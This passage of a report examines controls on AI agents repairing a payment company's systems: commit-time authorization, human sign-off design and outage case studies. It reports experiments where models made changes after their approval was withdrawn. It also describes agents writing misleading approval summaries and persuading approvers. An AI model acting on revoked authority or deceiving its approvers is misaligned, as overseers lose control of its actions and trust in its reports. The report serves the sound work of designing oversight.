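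The proposed solution, commit-time authorization, has the service check permission in the same indivisible step as the change. The service needs at least one justification that meets all of these conditions:

1. The approval is still live and covers this exact change.
2. The facts it depended on, such as the contents of a script, are still true.
3. Any steps that had to come first are complete.
4. The request matches the approved target, operation and content.
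5. Nobody has canceled the line of work that the request belongs to.

A service that checks these conditions separately can make a change that no live approval covers. Suppose an owner gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for the new version but then withdraws it. If the service relies on approval 3 for live status and approval 4 for the version number, it will change version 8 without a valid approval. Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, requires every piece of evidence to belong to the same justification.

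In an experiment with 18 synthetic tasks, five language models had instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The models received no signal, a notice of the change, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often they completed the task with an unauthorized change when the service had no protection:

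| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer results because its provider refused some of the requests. The first column is partly unfair to the models, since they couldn't have discovered some of the changes. But their ordinary tools could have revealed the change in 14 of the 36 cases. In those 14, GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorized change in eight and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in nine. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol greatly because the model used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. The other models checked much less often. The payment company's gateway should therefore notify the specialist when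 the specialist's grant ends, but can't rely on the specialist to stop.

Santos-Grueiro also gave the models two coding tasks, each of which required fixing a real bug from a software library's history and publishing the result. In some runs, the owner withdrew permission to publish to the live system after the agent had read the approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models each did both tasks twice under these conditions with ordinary publication and twice with protected publication, for 12 runs of each kind. Ordinary publication, which checked only that the target hadn't changed, applied all 12 revoked writes. Protected publication applied none of the 12 in its runs, and in separate runs it allowed all 12 writes that still had approval.

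Only the protected version checked the approval, so the difference in blocked writes follows from the design. When protection was on and the agents weren't told that the approval had been withdrawn, none of the three models checked whether it was still valid before trying to publish, although the instructions named a command for this. After the refusal, they published to a separately approved test system in 11 of the 12 runs, as the instructions allowed, and stopped in the other. All the code these models published passed its tests, including the unauthorized versions, so a company that looked only at test results would have missed the problem. The other two models rarely finished the tasks.

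Waiting for human approval can create the same gap. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause an action while a person reviews it. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain didn't check again for changes before running the approved action. In 23 test runs, it applied 28 writes that had lost their authority during the pause, and CommitGate refused all 28 in matching runs. If the payment company's approver takes six minutes to answer, the database may no longer be in the state the request described.

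### Cost and limits of the final check

CommitGate's check added less than 1 millisecond on average compared with a simpler program applying the same policy. The complete path, including issuing the permission and making the change, took 47 to 57 milliseconds. At $2,000 a minute, that whole delay would cost the payment company less than $2.

Checking is harder when one system holds the approvals and another makes the change. CommitGate then uses a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact change that expires after a short time. If the owner withdraws the approval after the system issues the reservation, the agent can still use it until it expires:

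longest delay before use = reservation length + 2 × clock error

With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the change could happen up to 1.002 seconds after the reservation is issued. To make withdrawal take effect immediately, a company would need a way to cancel reservations or a single step that coordinates both systems.

A reservation can also be too short. In a test with 16 workers running inside one program, the typical delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds, so almost all 100-millisecond reservations expired before use. Running each worker as a separate program cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of reservations succeeded when the workers changed different items. When all 16 tried to change the same item, only one succeeded, because its change invalidated the others' reservations. Several agents repairing one database could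 therefore block each other's work and need new permission each time.

The design has other limits that matter during an incident. It assumes that the approval service is honest and available, and Santos-Grueiro didn't test what happens when that service fails. The payment company would need a fallback, like the access keys that Google stores offline. The policy must also name every fact that matters. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that another paper reported 44.5% invalid changes for its own reconstruction of the design, though that test used a different policy and final check.

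Every change also has to go through the check. If the specialist's scheduled job goes through the gateway at 04:00, the gateway will refuse it because the grant has expired, but if the job runs inside the database's own scheduler, it bypasses the gateway. Even when the check works perfectly, it only confirms that a live approval covers the exact change, and the person who gave that approval may have misunderstood what they were approving.

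## Requiring a human to sign off

A failover of the payments database exceeds the $250,000 loss limit, so a named person has to approve it before the gateway runs it. This sign-off protects the company only if that person understands the request and sometimes says no.

### What a valid sign-off needs

The request should go to a named person who has the right to refuse. If it goes to a shared chat channel, everyone may assume somebody else has checked it. For the right to refuse to be real, an engineer who turns down a request in good faith shouldn't be blamed for the extra minutes of outage.

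An approval prompt may need more than two options. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the simplest systems offer only "allow" and "deny", while others let the person edit the action or attach comments. An engineer who is unsure at 02:00 would benefit from a button to request another check.

The request has to give the exact action and target. A UT Austin lecture warns that "Approve deployment" is not enough. In its example, an agent that wants to publish a make-up quiz submits a request listing the student, the opening and closing times, a digital fingerprint of the questions, and conditions such as nobody having attempted the quiz yet.

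Even an exact command may not reveal what it will do, so the approver also needs the predicted effect from a dry run. If the failover command refers to "the standby", its effect depends on which server has that name when the command runs. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* tested 1,377 actions that language models proposed in controlled environments. When the approval covered only the command, its details or the session, 7.8% of the proposals had a broader, unsafe effect. None did when a program dry-ran the action, got approval for the predicted effect and checked the effect again just before execution.

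*Shall We Approve?* (2026) measured how much a report of a command's effects helps an automated approver. The test paired each dangerous task with a safe one that used a corresponding command. The approver blocked 61.8% of the safe commands without the report and 1.0% with it. With the report, it also blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands. The approver was a language model, but a person who sees only the command lacks the same information.

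The evidence should come from the gateway's own checks, because the requesting agent may have selected readings that support its diagnosis. The request should also state what will happen if nobody answers, because an engineer who ignores it is still making a decision.

### Two requests for the same failover

Here is a bad request:

> **Urgent: approval needed.** The database specialist has found a critical fault in the payments database and needs to apply the standard fix. All checks support this diagnosis. Every minute of delay costs $2,000. Approve or deny?

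The agent wrote the entire approval request. The engineer can't tell from it whether the "standard fix" is a restart or a deletion, and the only figure it includes is a reason to hurry.

A good request for the same action might look like this, with invented details:

| Part of the request | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Approver | Helen Marsh, on-call engineer, who can approve, refuse or ask for another check |
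| Action | Move live traffic from pay-main to pay-standby-2, once, before 02:20 |
| Reason for asking | Worst-case harm of $300,000, against a limit of $250,000 without approval |
| Dry run | Payments should resume within two minutes. The standby lacks about 300 payments from the last 40 seconds before the fault |
| Further effects | A failover normally starts a job that overwrites pay-main, which would erase those 300 payments. The gateway will block that job |
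| The gateway's own readings | Test payments have failed since 02:00. pay-main doesn't respond. pay-standby-2 responds and passes its integrity test |
| Not known | Why pay-main failed, so the standby could fail in the same way |
| If there is no answer | The gateway pages Jon Pike at 02:08. New payments wait in a queue, and the failover doesn't run |
| The specialist's explanation | At most 50 words, which open after the readings |

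This takes longer to read, but some evidence suggests the time is well spent. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, sometimes in a way that volunteers could see only from the agent's earlier steps. In the paper's main example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but it has built the file from raw invoice data that the user wanted to keep private.

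Each volunteer saw one of four formats:

| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

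Most of the improvement came from adding information. The effect of reorganizing it is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 19.7 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. With each of the two fullest formats, volunteers still approved 7 of 30 requests in which the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

For the payment company, replacing the short description with the best format would prevent 37 approvals in every 120 bad requests. At $300,000 each, that saves $92,500 per bad failover request, or $1,850 per request if 2% are bad, as before. The extra 17 seconds of reading cost about $560. The best format also led to seven more wrong refusals per 120 good requests, which cost about $690 per request if each refusal adds six minutes to the outage. The best format is therefore worth a little more than it costs even if every bad request is an honest mistake, and far more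 if an attacker is behind one.

The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and Hossain and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. Every second request the volunteers saw was bad, which should have kept them alert.

### Approving by habit

At work, bad requests are much rarer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were bad.

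Anthropic commissioned an experiment with more worrying results. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

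Anthropic was making a case for auto mode, in which a language model checks actions in place of the user. This checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, with nothing of their own at risk. An engineer responsible for a live payments database would probably be more careful, but might still tire after dozens of prompts.

Cutting the number of prompts doesn't always help, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds each supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually let through 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the request (40.3%).

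Another group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group let through about 20 percentage points more of the unrequested actions. The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

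The payment company should therefore decide as much as it can beforehand. Its loss limit already lets agents make twelve restarts without asking anyone, so the on-call engineer gets only a few requests that deserve attention. If prompts are too frequent, people may turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, in some cases because users had switched on a mode that allows everything. An engineer at the payment company shouldn't be able to switch the gateway to such a mode.

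It may also help to ask for approval of a whole repair at once. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of its plans. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous, but the higher rate suggests that they read it. One request could cover the failover and the checks that follow, as long as it lists every action and the gateway runs nothing else under that approval.

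An automated checker could screen requests before they reach the engineer. It shouldn't replace the engineer, because Anthropic found that an earlier version of its auto mode checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. After making auto mode the default, the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### When the approved action isn't the whole action

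An attentive engineer can still approve the wrong thing if the description is false. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that coding agents often write the summaries that users approve. An agent under an attacker's control can describe a harmless action and run a different one, much as the altered website deceived Bybit's signers. Weng proposes that software outside the agent write the description from the action itself, and that the approval be valid only for that exact action.

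The first part is difficult because the software has to work out what a low-level command does. Weng's prototype raised no warning for 10.0% of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary tools. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 everyday commands as impossible to inspect, and each of those would need a person's approval. Treating more tools as trusted would reduce the approval requests but let more misuse through. The payment company can mostly avoid this tradeoff because its gateway writes every command from a closed list, so the intended effect of each command is already known.

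A true description can also be incomplete. When an agent installs a software package, for example, the package may run scripts of its own. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 approval records with what happened after approval. Forty records omitted at least one kind of effect, such as writing files or using the network. The number fell to 17 after accounting for what such commands normally do, and to 13 after also accounting for the settings available at the time.

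Zhang and colleagues also tried predicting the effects before approval. In 17 workflows set aside for the test, adding the predictions to the record cut the number of missing effects from 10 to 3. Many of the missing effects were a normal part of the job, so these figures don't measure harm. But a routine effect can be harmful at the wrong moment. In the good request above, the job that follows a failover would erase the only copy of 300 payments, and an engineer who approved "fail over the database" might not have thought of that.

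### When the requester persuades the approver

The specialist might also talk the engineer into approving. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems changed people's opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly a debater's message length and speed, the advantage disappeared, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

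This doesn't transfer directly to an engineer on call. The people in the experiment were online survey participants who discussed policy with a stranger, typically for 14 minutes, and had nothing to authorize. The engineer has readings to check and will have to explain a bad decision, which should make them harder to persuade. But they may also have just woken up, and each minute of doubt costs $2,000. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences would have more effect.

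It does suggest limiting how much the agent can write, which is an easy precaution. The good request therefore allows the specialist 50 words and shows them last. Anthropic's automated checker goes further. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. The engineer should still see the specialist's explanation, because the specialist may be the only one to have noticed something important. If the engineer wants to know more, the gateway can run another check, which is safer than a long conversation with the specialist.

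### Approval in Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, an AI agent that investigates and repairs faults in its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* describes three modes that customers can choose from. In ReadOnly mode, the agent never takes action. In Review mode, it can read freely but needs approval to change anything. In Autonomous mode, it makes changes without approval.

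Some limits apply in every mode, and they act as a ceiling because no diagnosis can lift them. The agent starts with read-only permission, and the customer has to grant anything more. It never runs commands that delete resources or touch Key Vault, where Azure customers store passwords and keys.

The documentation includes a sample incident at 3:47 a.m., when a service called prod-api is short of memory. The agent recommends a restart and gives its evidence: memory has climbed since 1:30, there have been no recent deployments, and a restart fixed a similar problem in January. Two buttons below the recommendation are labeled "Approve" and "Deny".

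This is much better than the bad failover request, since the engineer can see the action, the target and the reasons. But the agent gathered all the evidence itself, partly from its own memory of past incidents. The sample includes no prediction of what the restart will interrupt, and the documentation doesn't specify what happens by default if nobody answers a request. These gaps may not matter much for a restart, but the company would want to fill them for a failover.

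The product separates the person who asks for a repair from the person who approves it. In Microsoft's example, a junior engineer asks the agent to fix a faulty setting. The engineer's role doesn't allow them to approve the agent's plan, so the agent sends it to an administrator.

An administrator can also let the agent run a command that its own account lacks permission for. In that case, the "Approve" button changes to "Grant permissions", and clicking it lets the agent run the command with the administrator's credentials. The new label helps distinguish approving an action from lending the agent authority, but an administrator who clicks by habit could still let the agent exceed the limits on its own account. The payment company should require a separate check before permissions are granted this way. Microsoft lists assigning roles among the changes an agent can make, and the company shouldn't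 let the agent's account do that.

### The emergency rule for nuclear operators

American nuclear plants also have to act quickly in emergencies, and Section 50.54(x) of the federal nuclear regulations allows them to depart from their license conditions or technical specifications then. A parallel rule in Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations allows this only in an emergency, when the action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent.

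Section 50.54(y) requires a licensed senior operator, "as a minimum", to approve the departure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, explains in *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* that this is the lowest-ranking person who may do so. The rule defers to expertise, since the plant's own staff can act without waiting for an official in Washington, but the emergency doesn't lower the rank required to approve a departure.

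This deference seems workable because the operators' competence is checked before the emergency. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, each operator and senior operator needs a license from the Commission, and the plant must run a requalification program for them. The approver also expects to answer for the decision. When the Commission voted on the proposed rule, Commissioner Roberts noted that the Commission should carefully consider the circumstances before taking enforcement action over a departure. That should reassure an operator who acts reasonably, though it doesn't promise immunity for unreasonable decisions.

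An agent meets few of these conditions. A company could test its database specialist on simulated incidents and issue it something like a license, but it would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or the prompt, because the agent might behave differently. No regulator backs the test, the agent isn't held accountable for its decisions, and a planted log entry could still mislead it.

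The agent can still notice that the normal rules don't fit and propose a departure from them. The on-call engineer then acts as the senior operator and decides whether to exceed the loss limit. The company has to give the engineer that power in advance. If only a director can approve a failover, the engineer will be in the same position as the dispatcher at Cerro Grande.

### When nobody answers

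Suppose the engineer's phone is off and nobody else will come in for five hours. The table compares four defaults for the failover, counting from the request, on the assumption that queuing new payments would cut the cost of the outage from $2,000 to $500 a minute.

| Default | Cost |
|---|---|
| Refuse, and wait for someone to come in | $600,000 |
| Queue payments as a holding action until someone comes in | $150,000 |
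| Page a second person after 5 minutes, who answers 6 minutes later | $22,000 |
| Run the failover after 10 minutes of silence | $20,000, plus up to $300,000 if it was the wrong action |

Refusing would leave the payment service down until morning and cost twice as much as the worst possible failover, so it is a poor default here. It suits the rebuild better, because a wrong deletion could cost $5 million. It also suits a coding agent whose work can wait, since a half-finished program does little harm overnight. Claude Code stops and asks a person if its checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and it shuts down if it is running where nobody can be asked.

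Queuing payments as a holding action reduces the harm from waiting for sign-off, but the queue has to work without the failed database. Someone should test that before an incident, since a queue that loses payments would be worse than an error message telling customers to try again.

Paging someone else has the smallest downside of the options in the table, provided the second person answers. If each person's response time averages six minutes and follows the same pattern as before, there is a 19% chance that the first engineer hasn't answered after ten minutes. Paging a second person after five minutes lowers the chance that neither has answered by then to 8%. Paging both at once lowers it to under 4%, but wakes two people every time.

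Although most failover requests are honest, an attacker could exploit a default that runs the failover after ten minutes of silence by making the request when the engineer is likely to be asleep, or by disrupting the paging system first. The default in effect raises the loss limit to at least $300,000 and adds a ten-minute delay. A company willing to risk that much should raise the limit openly and let the failover run at once.

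The payment company can combine the safer defaults by having the gateway queue payments as soon as it sends the request, page a second engineer after five minutes and a third after ten, and never treat silence as approval. At least one of the engineers should be reachable by a phone network that doesn't depend on the company's own systems, in case the outage also takes down the pager.

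## Measuring how much each limit slows the response

An approval that takes six minutes doesn't always add six minutes to an outage. If the gateway needs ten minutes to test the standby copy anyway, an engineer can approve the failover in the meantime. To find out what a limit costs, the company has to look at the whole time to mitigate, from the start of an incident until its harm to users stops. The response has five parts:

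| Part | Ends when | Limits that can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An alert or a person reports the fault | Usually none |
| Diagnosis | Responders choose an action | Narrow permissions, if the investigating agent can't read what it needs |
| Approval | The gateway has every approval it requires | Human sign-off, quorum rules and renewals of emergency grants |
| Execution | The action has finished | Narrow permissions, if the gateway wrongly refuses a step |
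| Verification | Test payments succeed | Emergency grants, if one expires before a second attempt |

Verification lengthens an outage only when the repair has failed, because a successful repair stops the harm before anyone confirms it. The final permission check when a change is made counts as part of execution and takes under a tenth of a second, so it barely slows the response.

Published timelines rarely separate these parts. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes a long outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites. Errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test caught them at 11:31. By 13:37 engineers were confident that an oversized configuration file was the cause, and at 14:30 they had a correct file in place worldwide. Detection therefore took 3 minutes, diagnosis took 126, and preparing, testing and deploying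 the fix took 53.

The timeline doesn't include approvals. Yet Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for preventing a repeat, reports that security systems blocked staff from using tools they needed for the repair. The 182 minutes include that delay, but nobody outside Cloudflare can tell where it falls. (The plan also puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't match the timeline.) The payment company can avoid this problem if its gateway records when each request arrives, when each approver answers, and when each action starts and ends.

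### What each design adds

This table uses the earlier average of 6 minutes per approver and $2,000 per minute of outage. It assumes no other useful work happens during the wait.

| Design | Average wait | Cost of the wait | What the company accepts in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-authorized restart | 0 minutes | $0 | Nobody checks the restart |
| One sign-off | 6 minutes | $12,000 | One person's mistake is enough to let a bad request through |
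| Two named approvers | 9 minutes | $18,000 | Either person can hold up a good request |
| Any two of five approvers | 2.7 minutes | $5,400 | A bad request has more chances to find two careless people |
| Four successive sign-offs | 24 minutes | $48,000 | The longest wait, though each step gets its own check |
| One emergency grant for all four steps | 6 minutes | $12,000 | The permission stays open for its full duration |

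Requiring approval from any two of five people costs less in the table than requiring a single sign-off, but only because the gateway pages five people instead of one. If any one of the same five could approve, the average wait would be 1.2 minutes and would cost $2,400. The second approval adds $3,000, which is little compared with the $5 million of harm a database deletion could do. The table leaves out the cost of waking five people, which may matter more to a small company than the $3,000.

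The grant in the table, unlike the earlier one for a database short of memory and disk space, covers steps that would exceed the loss limit, so an engineer has to approve it. One approval replaces four and saves $36,000. But if the grant lasts 60 minutes and the steps take 20, the database specialist may hold the permission for another 40 minutes. An end condition would shorten that time. The engineer also has to approve the last step before seeing the result of the first.

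If the specialist already knows all four commands, it can list them in a single request instead. That also costs $12,000, and the gateway runs only those commands. A grant is more useful when each step depends on the result of the previous one, which is often the case when nobody is sure what is wrong.

Some delays will also be much longer than the average. If response times follow the same exponential pattern as before, one sign-off in 20 takes more than 18 minutes and costs over $36,000. With four successive sign-offs, one repair in 20 waits more than 46 minutes, at a cost of over $92,000. A company that could survive the average delay but not these should page more people.

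### Replaying past incidents

The six-minute average is an assumption. To replace it, the company can replay its own past incidents with and without the limit:

1. An engineer writes down what responders did in each incident, and when each part of the response began and ended. If those responders had to wait for approvals, the engineer subtracts the waits to get a version without the limit.
2. The engineer marks every action that the limit would have delayed or refused.
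3. Each delayed action gets a wait drawn at random from the company's paging records, less any time that overlaps with other necessary work.
4. For each refused action that was needed, the engineer estimates how long a person would have taken to do it or to find another way.
5. The engineer also marks harmful actions that the limit would have stopped, and estimates the damage they did.

Step 4 is easy to leave out because a refusal doesn't appear in the approval records as a wait. Suppose the company replays 20 incidents and gets these invented results:

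| Repair needed | Incidents | Extra minutes in each | Total extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Failover, with one sign-off | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Rebuild, with any two of five approvers | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| An action missing from the agents' list | 1 | 40 | 40 |

The limits add 78.7 minutes across the 20 incidents, or about $7,870 per incident. One wrongful refusal causes just over half of the delay. A company that measured only waiting time would miss the refusal, and might hire more approvers when it should have added an action to the list. Wrongful refusals may be more common than this in practice, since Jing's sandboxed design denied about one in nine ordinary tasks.

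The limits cost $7,870 per incident, so they would pay for themselves if they prevented one worst-case failover in every 38 incidents. We can't tell from past incidents how likely that is, because an attacker may not have tried yet.

This kind of replay assumes that an agent under a limit would choose the same repairs as the people in the records, but it might not. For example, if a failover needs approval, the agent might try three restarts first. To find out, the company would have to run the agent itself on the saved incidents.

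Google already has much of what it would need to measure these delays. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it tests its agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the agent's investigation, and fixed rules score the final repair. The repair counts as correct only if every detail matches what experts have verified, down to the specific program and version. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests a record of the repair for the set of verified answers, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects it.

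The payment company could run each saved incident twice, once with the limit and once without. It would need to change the scoring, since a rule that requires the exact final repair would mark an agent wrong for queuing payments while it waited for approval. The logs also won't show what would have happened after an action nobody took at the time, such as restarting a service that people left alone, so the company would need a working copy of the system for those cases.

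A live trial would avoid these problems by assigning incidents at random to one rule or another. But outages vary so much in length that a small company could never finish the trial. Suppose time to mitigate averages an hour, with a standard deviation of an hour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-minute difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 1,570 incidents under each rule. At 20 incidents a year, the trial would take more than 150 years.

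### How much an agent can save without acting

Google has enough incidents to run randomized trials, and its results suggest that an agent can be useful even if it isn't allowed to change anything. One of its systems reads monitoring data, logs and records of similar incidents, then gives the on-call engineer a single likely cause and steps for checking it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that this help alone cut the mean time to mitigate by 10% in a randomized comparison.

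Google's investigation dashboards gather the evidence for each incident on one screen, using more than a hundred automated checks built by different product teams. The dashboards cut the mean time to mitigate by about 44% for the incidents they support.

In both cases, people still made the decision to act. On an hour-long outage, a 10% cut saves 6 minutes, as much time as one sign-off adds at the payment company. A 44% cut saves about 26 minutes, slightly more than four successive sign-offs add. An agent may therefore keep much of its value under a strict ceiling, especially when diagnosis takes most of the time, as it did at Cloudflare in November.

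There are several reasons to treat these figures cautiously. The 44% covers only supported incidents, which may be the ones engineers already understood well enough to write checks for. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a randomized comparison for the likely-cause system, but not for the dashboards. The dashboards also let engineers launch repairs directly from written procedures, so some of the saving may come from carrying out repairs faster.

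The engineers were also working on the incidents already, so there was little need to wait for someone to wake up and read a request. That wait accounts for most of the delay at the payment company.

The most useful missing figure is how much more time an agent saves when it can also act without approval. Google's AI Operator carries out some repairs this way, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report its time to mitigate. If acting without approval saved another 40%, a ceiling that prevented it would slow the response considerably, but there would be little reason to take the risk for another 2%.

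Google's figures compare results with and without AI assistance, so they don't show how narrow permissions, quorum rules, emergency grants and sign-off rank by speed. Ranking them would require testing all four on the same incidents, with the same agent and the same pool of approvers.

### When controls delayed the recovery

Without such a trial, the best evidence that controls can slow a recovery comes from companies where this has happened. On October 4, 2021, Facebook (now Meta) went offline for about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*). Facebook (2021) explained that a routine maintenance command had unintentionally disconnected its data centers from one another. A bug had kept an audit tool from stopping the command.

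The servers that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook registered the lost connection as a fault of their own and withdrew their network routes. This also broke many of the internal tools engineers would have used to investigate. Their usual remote access and the backup route were both down. Engineers had to travel to the data centers, which were hard to enter and held equipment that was hard to modify even in person. Activating the secure access procedures took extra time.

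Facebook still judged that much better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That may well be right, but Facebook did not say how many of the six hours were due to the access controls. The outage does show that a broken check can let a harmful command through while working locks delay the repair.

Cloudflare had a similar problem twice within three weeks. It says that in both outages its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, and that in some cases its internal systems depended on one another in a circle. Customers ran into such a circle in November because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel used Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots. When Turnstile failed, customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their settings.

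Cloudflare has since changed its emergency access, which previously only a handful of people could use and which gave them few tools. By spring 2026 the company had built backup authorization routes for 18 key services, and on April 7 more than 200 staff practiced using them. It hasn't published how much faster staff can now reach their tools, so a benefit is reasonable to expect but can't yet be quantified.

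The December outage at Cloudflare began with a change that spread too quickly, so we cannot conclude that the company simply had too many controls. To switch off an internal testing tool, engineers used a kill switch that reached every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), they had used the switch in earlier incidents and followed the standard procedure, but had never applied it to this type of rule. Doing so exposed an old bug and broke about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served, for around 25 minutes.

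Cloudflare therefore made ordinary changes slower and emergency access faster. Most configuration changes now go out in stages and are reversed automatically if something breaks. The payment company's engineers likewise need a quick way to reach the gateway when normal logins fail, but an agent should still restart one copy of the service before the other eleven.

The November outage complicates the case for narrow permissions. Prince traces it to a change in database permissions meant to control access more finely. The change made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a configuration file. The traffic software accepted at most 200 entries of that kind and crashed when it got more. Companies should introduce tighter permissions in stages too, and a gateway should refuse any request over its limit and keep running.

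### Compound's seven-day wait

Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service, had a much longer delay built into its rules. Each change requires two days of review and three days of voting by holders of its COMP tokens, and an approved change then waits in a "timelock". OpenZeppelin (2019), which audited the software, put the timelock's delay at two days or more. The timelock gives users time to withdraw their money if the administrators turn malicious, but OpenZeppelin warned that it would also stop honest administrators from acting on a critical bug.

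That happened two years later, on September 29, 2021, when an approved change introduced a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than Compound owed them. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* quotes Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, saying that no administrator could turn off the distribution and that any fix would take seven days.

According to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), someone proposed temporarily stopping the payouts within hours of the bug's discovery. A large majority voted for the proposal, but the proposer canceled it on October 6 because it would have broken other services that relied on claiming COMP. A better fix took effect on October 8, nine days after the bug.

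The delay seems to have been expensive. Leshner said the loss could not exceed 280,000 tokens, then worth about $80 million, because the faulty contract held a limited supply. The Block reported that users had already claimed about 168,000 and that 112,000 were left. Two weeks after the bug appeared, the newsletter reported that users had returned 163,000 wrongly claimed tokens, that about 200,000 more were still outstanding, and that another 130,000 had been at risk. These add up to 493,000, which is more than Leshner's maximum, so more tokens apparently reached the contract after he spoke. The payment company should check for the same weakness in any loss limit that relies on a balance, since another system may top up the balance during the incident.

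The wait helped by giving people time to find the fault in the stopgap. But the same process had let the original bug through, with 729,781 votes for and none against, and then delayed the repair. Compound lacked a quick, reversible way to stop the payouts while everyone worked out the proper fix.

### Intruders who move faster than approvers

An outage costs the payment company the same amount every minute, but the damage from an intruder can grow suddenly. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system to others. It averaged 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes.

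Suppose an agent notices the intruder at once and needs approval to cut off the affected machine. If one person's response time averages six minutes, the chance of no answer within four minutes is 51%. If the gateway pages five people and any of them can approve, that chance falls to about 4%. Even then, the chance of no answer within 27 seconds is 69%.

No approval process will reliably act faster than the fastest intruders, so the company should let agents take containment steps that cause little disruption, such as blocking an address or disconnecting one machine, without asking. The loss limit still has to apply to these steps, because an attacker could fake an intrusion to get agents to disconnect the payment service.

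Another widely quoted figure overstates how quickly defenders must respond. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. When one criminal group broke in and passed its access to another, the median time before the hand-off was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. This is the time until the second group gets access, not until it does damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations.

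Intruders also go unnoticed for a long time. In Mandiant's investigations, the median time before detection rose from 11 days to 14. Faster detection would help far more against an intruder who has been inside for two weeks than saving six minutes on an approval. CrowdStrike and Mandiant sell security services and draw on their own cases, so their figures may not represent a typical company.

Fast intruders are also a reason to keep approvals for destructive actions. Kutscher describes ransomware groups deleting backups from cloud storage so that victims can't recover without paying. If such a group took over the database specialist, a slow approval for deleting backups would be the company's best protection. An intrusion justifies disconnecting a machine quickly, but it is unlikely to require an agent to delete the backups within four minutes.

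### Repairs that nobody listed

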